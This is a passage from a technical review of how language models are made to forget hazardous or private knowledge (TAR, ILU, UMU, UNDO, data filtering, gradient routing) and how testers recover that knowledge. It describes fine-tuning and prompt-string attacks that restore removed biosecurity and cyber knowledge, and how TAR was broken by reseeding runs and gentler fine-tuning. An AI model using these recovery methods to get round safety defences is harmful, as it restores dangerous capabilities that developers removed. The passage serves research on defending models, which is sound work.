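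The approximation obscures the fact that fine-tuning can erase differences in starting weights. Suppose a model has a single weight and a bowl-shaped loss, and each fine-tuning step moves the weight 5% of the remaining distance to the minimum. After 64 steps, about 4% (0.95^64) of any difference in the starting weight remains, and after 500 steps almost none does. If fine-tuning always ended in the same place, no choice of starting weights could protect the model. The loss of a real network has a more complicated shape, so TAR can work, but only by finding starting weights from which ordinary fine-tuning gets stuck or goes in the wrong direction.

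The choice of L_TR affected which steps of the simulated attack failed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the copy's ordinary training loss, the attack failed for a few steps and then recovered. When they tried to raise the copy's entropy instead, the attack eventually failed at every step. Entropy is highest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens.

They tested the result on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and on the unrelated subjects in MMLU. The scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

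| Subject | Original model | RMU: before → after attack | TAR: before → after attack | Unrelated subjects: original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

No earlier method had come close to this. The defence lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by about 11 points, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was less reliable when the attacker trained an adapter or used certain learning rates.

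### Other ways to simulate the attack

MUDMAN keeps the rehearsal but is designed to do less damage. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning leaves the parts of the network that produce harmful answers dormant. These parts then have almost no effect on the output, so their gradients are close to zero and further unlearning barely changes them. In this account, rehearsal helps because fine-tuning the copy reactivates these parts, and the gradients then show which weights to change. MUDMAN also uses the gradient on the retain set to filter out of each unlearning update any changes that would disrupt other knowledge. The researchers allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one point and report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR.

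AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the step-by-step attacker with an auxiliary network. According to *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), this network generates low-rank changes to the weights, like those an adapter would add, and the developer trains the model to withstand them. The range of attacks used in training then depends on what the network learns to generate rather than on a list of datasets and settings.

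Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, don't simulate an attack at all. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss L_u:

$$\min_\theta\;L_u(\theta)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w f_\theta;D)\right|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here f_θ is the model's output, w is a hypothetical factor that multiplies it, and ℓ is the training loss on a harmless dataset D, usually the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not lower the loss on D, so fine-tuning on D could not improve the model in this way. This is a weak condition because it concerns only the scaling factor, while fine-tuning can change billions of parameters. The case for ILU therefore depends on experiments.

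In those experiments, ILU largely preserved the unlearning during ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on six everyday tasks, such as classifying news and judging film reviews. With RMU alone, accuracy on the forgotten subject rose from 32% after unlearning to an average of 58% during fine-tuning. With ILU added, it rose from 32% to an average of 35%, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as it did with RMU alone. Using three harmless datasets in the penalty was no better than using one. Using the forget set instead was worse, probably because that rewards the model for doing well on the material it should forget.

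ILU gave less protection when the fine-tuning data came from the forgotten subject. One pass over 60 examples from the forget set raised accuracy from 32% to 46% with ILU. Accuracy reached 64% with RMU alone and 40% with sharpness-aware unlearning. ILU therefore seems to protect better when a clinic fine-tunes a model in good faith than when someone is trying to recover the material.

ILU takes far less computation than TAR. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, ILU took 118 minutes to train and TAR took 7,442, or just over five days. During ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten subject averaged 30% with either TAR or ILU, and 39% with NPO alone.

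### What happened when others tested TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the original code to rerun three of the attacks on the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had published, five times each with different random seeds. The accuracy originally reported was near guessing for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. These figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so the average over runs is a poor measure of the protection a model offers.

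Averaging over different attacks can also hide the ones that succeed. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks. Only two of them trained an adapter, and those two largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the average would still be under 31%.

Qi and colleagues also looked at how the defence worked. In the attacks that sometimes failed, the gradients were very large during the first few steps, and the resulting weight changes probably damaged the model too badly for it to relearn anything. When they made the start of fine-tuning gentler, the loss fell smoothly and most of the accuracy returned every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their first choice of loss, where the attack failed early and then recovered. Maximizing entropy had apparently removed this weakness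 only for the kinds of fine-tuning that the rehearsal included.

Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which should contain none of the unlearned material, also restored much of the biosecurity score. In this report's terms, TAR had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

The side effects were worse than the MMLU scores suggested:

| Test | Original model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
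| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The model often wrote nonsense when it had to produce more than a letter, even for questions such as "What is microbiology?". An earlier published version was more fluent on basic biology but retained more of the subject it was meant to forget. It scored near 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. They accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but object to broad claims of durability based on a narrow set of attacks. *TamperBench*, a testing toolkit from the research organization FAR.AI, addresses narrow testing by searching for effective training settings separately for each pairing of model and attack. Its first round covered 21 open-weight models,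 some with added defences.

### A model that learns nothing also relearns nothing

Suppose fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score on forgotten questions from 20 to 46 and its score on a new task from 60 to 84. A defence that halved the effect of all training would limit the first score to 33, but it would also limit the second to 72. The defence would not target relearning specifically, and the clinic would find it hard to adapt the model to its letters.

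TAR and AntiDote both include a loss that preserves the model's abilities, but as Li, Tao and colleagues point out, it applies to the model before any simulated attack. A model could therefore keep its current abilities but lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks through later training. TAR's exploding gradients are one possible cause. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with TAR learned the six everyday tasks as well as the others did, with an average accuracy of 86.2%, against 85.8% for ILU. They trained that model themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the published TAR model kept its plasticity.

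### Two reference models

Li, Tao and colleagues propose Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), which changes what the developer preserves during rehearsal. The developer starts with a model θ₀ that has already undergone ordinary unlearning and trains an adapter on top of it as the defence. In each of 100 rounds, the developer retrains a copy of the defended model on forgotten answers for 20 steps, using a second, temporary adapter. The developer records the change in the weights, Δ, after 5, 10 and 20 steps and adds each version to the defended model.

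After the update, the defended model should still withhold the forgotten answers, and its predictions on the retain set should stay close to those of a reference model. UMU uses θ₀ + Δ as the reference, where θ₀ is the model before the update and Δ is the update, rather than the more obvious choice of θ₀ alone.

To see the difference, let p be the defended model's next-token probabilities after the update, q₀ those of θ₀ and q_Δ those of θ₀ + Δ. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, averaged over the retain set:

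$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_j q_j\log q_j-\sum_j q_j\log p_j$$

Only the second sum depends on the defence's weights, φ. Writing L_old for the loss with reference q₀ and L_match for the loss with reference q_Δ, and subtracting one gradient from the other, gives

$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{old}}=\nabla_\phi L_{\text{match}}+\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\sum_j (q_{\Delta,j}-q_{0,j})\log p_j\right]$$

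The extra term contains exactly the change that the update made to the reference's predictions, and it pulls the defended model back toward its state before the update. Suppose the update raises the probability of a correct retained token from 0.60 to 0.70 in both models. The gradient with respect to that token's score is p − q, where p is the defended model's probability and q is the reference's. With the matched reference, the gradient is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, so training leaves the improvement in place. With the old reference, it is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so gradient descent lowers the probability again. Over many rounds, this trains the defence to cancel the effects of fine-tuning in general.

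Li, Tao and colleagues call the update's effect on retained answers ordinary learning. That is generous, because the update comes from relearning forgotten answers and may also make some retained answers worse. If a retained answer's probability had fallen from 0.60 to 0.50 in both models, the comparison with the matched reference would have allowed that too.

Whether the old reference really hinders new learning depends on the direction of its gradient. One small training step on the retention loss changes the loss on a new task by approximately

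$$-\eta\lambda\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\cos(g,g_{\text{task}})$$

where g is the gradient of the retention loss, g_task that of the new task's loss, η the learning rate and λ the weight of the retention loss. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the new task harder, and reducing λ only makes the harm smaller. In a training run on TOFU, the cosine stayed negative with the old reference and approached zero with the matched one.

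After the last round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of each of the five most recent versions of the defence for ten steps on a news-classification task and uses the results to choose one. The developer then merges that adapter into the model's weights and discards the rest, so the released file is an ordinary model.

### Results on TOFU

The main tests on Llama 3.2 3B used 40 questions about two invented authors. To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on about four of the questions (10%) and scored it on the rest. They tried several learning rates and training lengths and kept the highest score. Scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the same order in the model's answer. Mismatched questions and answers score 19.7 on average. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The last column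 gives accuracy on classifying news after separate fine-tuning on that task. The original model's accuracy is 86.72%.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on 10% of the forget set | After training on general instructions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.32 | 45.41 | 20.98 | 82.03 |
| Gradient difference, UMU | 18.45 | 24.98 | 19.08 | 85.16 |
| RMU | 14.04 | 87.97 | 20.33 | 79.69 |
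| RMU, UMU | 13.69 | 52.34 | 15.35 | 83.98 |
| NPO | 18.31 | 18.15 | 18.47 | 83.50 |
| NPO, UMU | 17.73 | 15.13 | 14.86 | 86.05 |

UMU can only strengthen the unlearning already done by the method it is added to. With gradient difference, it removed most of the recovery and improved learning of the new task. The result with RMU was much weaker. Without UMU, four questions were enough to restore nearly all the unlearned knowledge, and with UMU the model still recovered to 52.34, higher than gradient difference without UMU.

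The attack seems to miss some of the remaining knowledge. It produced no recovery after NPO alone, but Yoon and colleagues recovered names from TOFU models after NPO by fine-tuning on questions about other authors. There is also no score for a retrained model given the same few questions, so we can't tell how much of the remaining rise, from 18.45 to 24.98 with gradient difference, comes only from practice with the style of the answers.

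The next table separates the two parts of UMU, using gradient difference throughout.

| Reference model | Learning trials used to choose the version | After training on 10% of the forget set | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 45.41 | 82.03 |
| Before the update | No | 25.58 | 76.17 |
| Before the update | Yes | 23.89 | 78.91 |
| After the update | No | 24.52 | 82.42 |
| After the update | Yes | 24.98 | 85.16 |

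This is the clearest example of the confound. All four defended models look about equally resistant, but their accuracy on the new task differs by up to nine points. If recovery were the only measure reported, the model at 78.91 would have ranked best.

Matching the reference adds 6.25 points to new-task accuracy, with or without the learning trials. By itself, it brings the model back to about the level of undefended gradient difference. The learning trials, which used examples of the same news task, raise accuracy further, to 85.16. On three tasks that played no part in the choice (film reviews, paraphrases and school mathematics), full UMU was only 0.9 to 1.3 points better than gradient difference. It is therefore safer to say that UMU avoids a loss of plasticity than that it makes models learn better.

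Cutting the weight on the old reference to a tenth of its usual value raised new-task accuracy to 81.44%, but recovery went back up to 44.12. At three times the usual weight, recovery fell to 9.74 with the old reference and 11.32 with the matched one, and new-task accuracy was 74.36% and 84.62% respectively. The ten-point gap in accuracy strongly supports the matched reference. It is puzzling that recovery depends so heavily on a loss that covers only retained material. Recovery scores near 10 are also well below what mismatched answers would get, so these models may be avoiding the right words, which we wouldn't expect from a model that never knew them.

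The same question arises with FaithUn, a benchmark about real people the model learned about in pretraining. When Llama 3.2 3B was unlearned with gradient difference and then trained on a tenth of the forget set, adding UMU lowered recovery from 48.13% to 11.11%. But before that training, the model answered none of the multiple-choice questions correctly, with or without UMU. Guessing would get some right, so a score of zero suggests that the model can still tell which option to avoid.

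### How far the evidence goes

Li, Tao and colleagues tested models with three and four billion weights. UMU has to rehearse separately for each unlearned model, which at this size took 0.55 hours on one consumer graphics card for a model unlearned with NPO. The rehearsal trains only low-rank adapters, for 20 steps at a time. In a further test on TOFU, UMU also reduced recovery when the attacker could change every weight, for all four unlearning methods tested. That test used only the three-billion-weight Llama, and the researchers leave attacks designed specifically against UMU to future work.

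Their experiments compare UMU with sharpness-aware unlearning but not with TAR, ILU, MUDMAN or AntiDote, so it is unclear which method resists relearning most for a given loss of plasticity. TAR withstood most of its developers' attacks, including long ones, but some of those attacks succeeded when Qi and colleagues repeated them with different random seeds. Nobody outside the team has yet published a comparable test of UMU.

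## Removal by new weights, or by never teaching the knowledge

Rehearsal defences try to protect a model whose weights already hold the knowledge to be forgotten. A developer can instead copy the model's behaviour into new weights, keep the knowledge out of the training data, or confine it during training to weights that are easy to delete.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

The fresh student in the Korean experiment relearned almost as slowly as the retrained model it imitated. Lee and colleagues also trained students to imitate teachers that had only had ordinary unlearning. These students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a retrained model.

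The student doesn't inherit the hidden knowledge because it never has access to the teacher's weights. The teacher influences it only through the next-token probabilities in the Kullback–Leibler loss. Suppose one teacher still has Ilona Varga's birthplace somewhere in its weights, another never learned it, and both give identical probabilities throughout the distillation text. From the same random start, they would produce identical students. More generally, let Y be the hidden fact and Q all the teacher's predictions on the distillation text. If the text itself reveals nothing about Y, then

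$$I(Y;\theta_{\text{student}})\le I(Y;Q)$$

The student can't hold more information about the fact than the teacher's predictions reveal.

The student can still learn whatever the teacher's predictions reveal. If the teacher gives Szeged an oddly low probability, the student learns to do the same, and if some sentence in the text still leads the teacher to predict the answer, the student learns the answer. The quality of the teacher therefore matters. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%. A teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set, solved 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems. Its student resisted relearning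 better than the RMU teacher's student did.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. UNDO, the cheaper version that Lee and colleagues propose, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. If θ_u is the unlearned model, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is a set of random weights like those of a new model, α sets how far the old weights shrink and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is simply the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. The student then imitates the undamaged unlearned model until it has regained 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

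More damage made both relearning and repair take longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 before the gain was worthwhile. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, enough for the first unlearning step, because the distillation text needs no labels. That text can even include Korean, since the student learns from the teacher's predictions, not from the actual next words.

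The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, having distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining corpus. The damage was also mild, because the settings they used (α = 0.25 and β = 0) shrink every weight by a quarter and leave the weights' relative sizes unchanged, so the student was far from freshly initialized. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a developer with the full corpus could achieve.

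The extra cost would be small for some developers. Companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could run unlearning on the large model first.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who knows before training which knowledge is unwanted can filter it out of the data. This directly produces the model that unlearning is meant to approximate, one trained without that data.

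*Deep Ignorance* did this for the biology that WMDP tests, using models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set, and a word search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents with very little compute. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used for training.

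The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For both main filtered models, it used only the word search to filter the first 500 billion tokens, which removed 8.4% of the documents. The classifier affected only the last 50 billion tokens, a final stage with more scientific and instructional text, where it cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They scored no better than chance on the WMDP questions when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

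The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject. A clinic that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own letters would probably not restore the missing knowledge.

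Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. The researchers point out that someone who can find a passage for the model could also read it without the model. The weakness probably matters most for hazardous work that requires combining many sources.

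The effect of filtering also depends on what a developer wants to remove. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to misuse. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

### What later studies found about filtering

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. The 2026 studies used smaller models, but they trained several sizes, so they could look for trends.

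Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens, which would keep the rest of a history article that has one paragraph on cholera. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the finished document-filtered model, and less than 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered one. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

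Filtering was less impressive at resisting fine-tuning. In the models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token filtering took 13 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found an even smaller margin. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then counted how many tokens of PubMed medical papers a filtered model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Their own method adds suppression to the filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

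| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, although the largest model used slightly different settings. It barely raised the loss on general text but did somewhat more harm on biology. Like the rehearsal defences, DETER is meant to make a model slower to learn the subject than one that was never trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* had tried something similar by adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

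In one study 100,000 tokens undid the filter, while in another 300 million did not, probably in part because the studies measured different things. The first measured loss on PubMed papers, which a model can lower by learning their distinctive style and vocabulary. The second, *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether models could answer questions. A third result fits this explanation. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from a Wikipedia training set of 3.7 billion tokens. Their filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one, compared with 13 million after RMU. The 85 million tokens are well over half of the biology in the original data. Wikipedia's biology articles read much like its other articles, so the model could not lower its loss much by learning their style.

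Even the strongest of these results offers little protection when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs costs about $50 in computing time. They also trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, on data without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but had almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which has three billion weights.

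Neither figure includes the training data, which the *Deep Ignorance* team expects to be the main obstacle. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and the team thinks genuinely dangerous text may be much harder to assemble. A filter's protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the removed text is to find.

Filtering still counts as removal, since someone had to teach these models the subject.

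### Confining the knowledge to deletable weights

Filters make mistakes. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold that removed far more text, as long as the model was large enough to learn what it needed from the remaining text.

Gradient routing, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024), is another way to cope with missed documents. The developer decides which data may change which parts of the network. The model trains on everything, but text on the unwanted subject mainly changes a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

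Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer. In their smallest-scale test, which aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, that meant one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 units. Training then treats text in three ways:

- For text labelled as Spanish, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. If the gradient is (g_reserved, g_rest), the update uses (g_reserved, 0).
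- For text confidently labelled as English, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds as usual and any weight may change.

Spanish stories that the labels missed fall into the third case. The reserved weights are already good at Spanish when the model trains on these stories, so the model relies on those weights and most of the new learning happens there too, where it is removed when the weights are deleted. Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a run where the labels had missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter, the model would learn fully from every missed token. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to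 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though the range is very small.

In the Wikipedia test, where the labels came from a real classifier, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Training was about 5–6% less efficient. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with the strict filter, and the later stages of fine-tuning closely matched those of a model trained with a weaker filter. SGTM was therefore as durable as filtering, but no more so.

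In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to five billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. A developer can delete any combination of modules, so one training run can produce every version of the model, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. At every size, GRAM's performance was close to filtering's on both the removed subject and the rest. When the researchers hid half of the labels at random, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question and note that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

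GRAM's removal is also less strict than SGTM's. In the main experiments on sensitive subjects, text about virology changed the virology module and, half of the time, the shared weights too. The fine-tuning test used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the knowledge.

Anyone who publishes such a model has to delete the modules first, or users can simply switch them back on.

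### How the model first learned a fact

The original training can also make later unlearning easier without setting any weights aside. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same invented facts in different forms and then tried to remove some of them. One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people, such as who someone's father was, and the other was an extended version of TOFU. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

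Facts learned from several paraphrases were easier to remove than facts learned from a single sentence, even though models also learned the paraphrased facts better. In the first dataset, Llama 2's average probability of the right answer on unseen wordings was 0.68 after learning from paraphrases and 0.47 after learning from single sentences. A plausible reason is that a model ties a fact learned in one wording to that wording, so unlearning has to suppress each route to the fact separately.

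Facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them from a paragraph that also contained facts it should keep. The developer faces this problem if Varga wants only her birthplace deleted and her page gives it next to her published work. Wu and colleagues suggest separating such material before training, based on what people are likely to ask to have removed.

The experiments used only facts taught by fine-tuning and two unlearning methods, one of them gradient ascent. They measured how well the models forgot but did not test whether later training brought the facts back. Sondej and Yang's results suggest that better forgetting with less damage might last longer, but that is a guess.

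### Requests that arrive after training

| | Distillation with UNDO | Filtering | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer chooses what to remove | After training | Before training | Before training |
| Extra compute | 60–80% of retraining | Under 1% of training | About 5–6% of training (SGTM) |
| Labels | About 0.01% of the data | All of the data, with few misses | Much of the data, and misses do less harm |
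| Largest language model tested | About 2 billion weights | 6.9 billion | 5 billion (GRAM) |
| Effort needed to relearn | Close to a retrained model's in small tests, less clear on Gemma | That of a model never taught the subject | About the same as with filtering |

Filtering and localization suit hazardous subjects, because a developer can identify subjects such as virology and cyberattacks before training starts. They are of little use to Varga, who makes her request after the model is finished. To filter out her page, the developer would have had to anticipate that request. Localization helps only if the request matches an existing module. Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 modules, on children's stories, while a model may have learned about millions of people. Exact deletion by subtraction wouldn't help her either, because her page was in the pretraining data.

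That leaves distillation, or retraining without the page. For a hazardous subject that someone identifies late, distillation has an advantage because it needs only a small labelled sample, while finding every relevant document to remove before retraining would be slow. For Varga that advantage mostly disappears. The developer already knows which page to delete, so doesn't need to label anything, and full retraining takes only 25% to 67% more compute than UNDO at its strongest setting. Retraining also doesn't depend on whether the first unlearning step worked.

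Either way, the developer would have to collect requests and handle many in one run, so people would wait for the next version of the model. A company that regularly distils new small models could include the latest requests each time. Nobody has tested whether this would remove a single fact such as a person's birthplace. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a whole language, to half of arithmetic and to two hazardous subjects. A teacher model that has been made to forget one fact may still reveal it in a sentence nobody thought to check.

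## How removal is tested, and what a test can show

A test on the day of release shows how one set of weights answers one set of questions, not how the model will behave after other people change those weights. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, for example, two student models had nearly the same outputs but relearned at very different speeds. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can be indistinguishable from outside and still behave differently after one harmless update, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

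Even on release day, how much a model appears to have forgotten depends on the kind of question used to test it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions that reach a forgotten fact through six kinds of reasoning, and measured forgetting as the percentage fall from the original model's accuracy. With one unlearning method, which subtracts a fine-tuning update from the weights, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 63.5% on questions that required chaining two facts together, such as which continent a person's country is in, and by 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The measure doesn't correct for guessing, so part of the gap may come from some questions being easier to guess.

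### What a test of persistence needs

The most important requirement is a control, meaning a model that never learned the material and goes through the same later changes. Dorna and colleagues compare how much the two models gain from the same relearning:

$$r=\frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}$$

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and the unlearned model's rises from 0.30 to 0.50, r is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, because the unlearned model gained twice as much from the same text. Dorna and colleagues use this ratio to judge metrics, but it is just as useful for judging a model.

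*UNO* (2025) shows how much the control matters. It trained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of a class they had unlearned. Every unlearned model regained less than the retrained control with handwritten digits, but more with celebrity faces. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little.

Testers who can't retrain a large language model can use one released before the facts were published as a comparison. They can also teach a model invented facts, as in TOFU, and keep a copy that was never taught them.

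The facts used for relearning should differ from those used for scoring, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Papers still often ignore this. *BLADE* (2026) relearned on the forget set itself, with one pass, one learning rate and one random seed. Both its own method and a rival did badly, but the test cannot show how much of that result came from the models learning the facts anew. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, scores questions about forgotten material that were held out from relearning. It also reports the change on matched questions about retained material. If both scores rise by ten points, the fine-tuning has probably repaired the model or given it practice with the format.

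A tester should also try several training settings and report the worst result, since changing only the random seed was enough to break TAR. *TamperBench* keeps the most damaging setting that leaves the model useful. But the worst result from many runs is partly due to chance. If 20 runs each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be almost 4 points too high. The tester should therefore run the same search on the control, or can choose the setting using half of the held-out facts and report the score on the other half.

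Testing quantization takes little compute. The tester rounds the weights of the unlearned model, the original and the control, and ideally those of the fine-tuned copies too, because users often fine-tune and quantize the same model.

The last requirement is a measure of plasticity, such as accuracy on an unrelated task after fine-tuning. Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same relearning procedure to 11 unlearned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them on WMDP. The copy unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points. Six copies regained about one point or less, but three of those had hardly changed during unlearning and the other three had collapsed. To detect collapse, they measured how much unlearning had changed the model's gradients on general text. The change was between 11% and 15% in the collapsed copies and at most about 2% in the rest.

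### When the test teaches the answer

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many recovery tests may themselves supply the knowledge they appear to recover. The team wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of TOFU to recover, so the training questions must have helped it guess. Some may also have given clues about authors in the test, since there were ten questions per author, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

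They raise the same objection to tests that leave the weights unchanged and search by computer for a string of text that draws out the answers. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, a 100-token string, found using fewer than ten questions, raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. A four-choice answer holds two bits, so 55% of about 1,300 answers hold 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all of those answers.

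This calculation is weak evidence on its own. Ten questions supply only 20 bits of answers, so the rest of the information would have to come from a model. That could be the original model, which the search also uses, or the unlearned one, in which case the test has worked as intended. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the test answers until it overfitted to them, found a string that worked on that model, and gave the same string to an untouched copy. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have given the copy answers, or it may just have made it better at multiple-choice questions.

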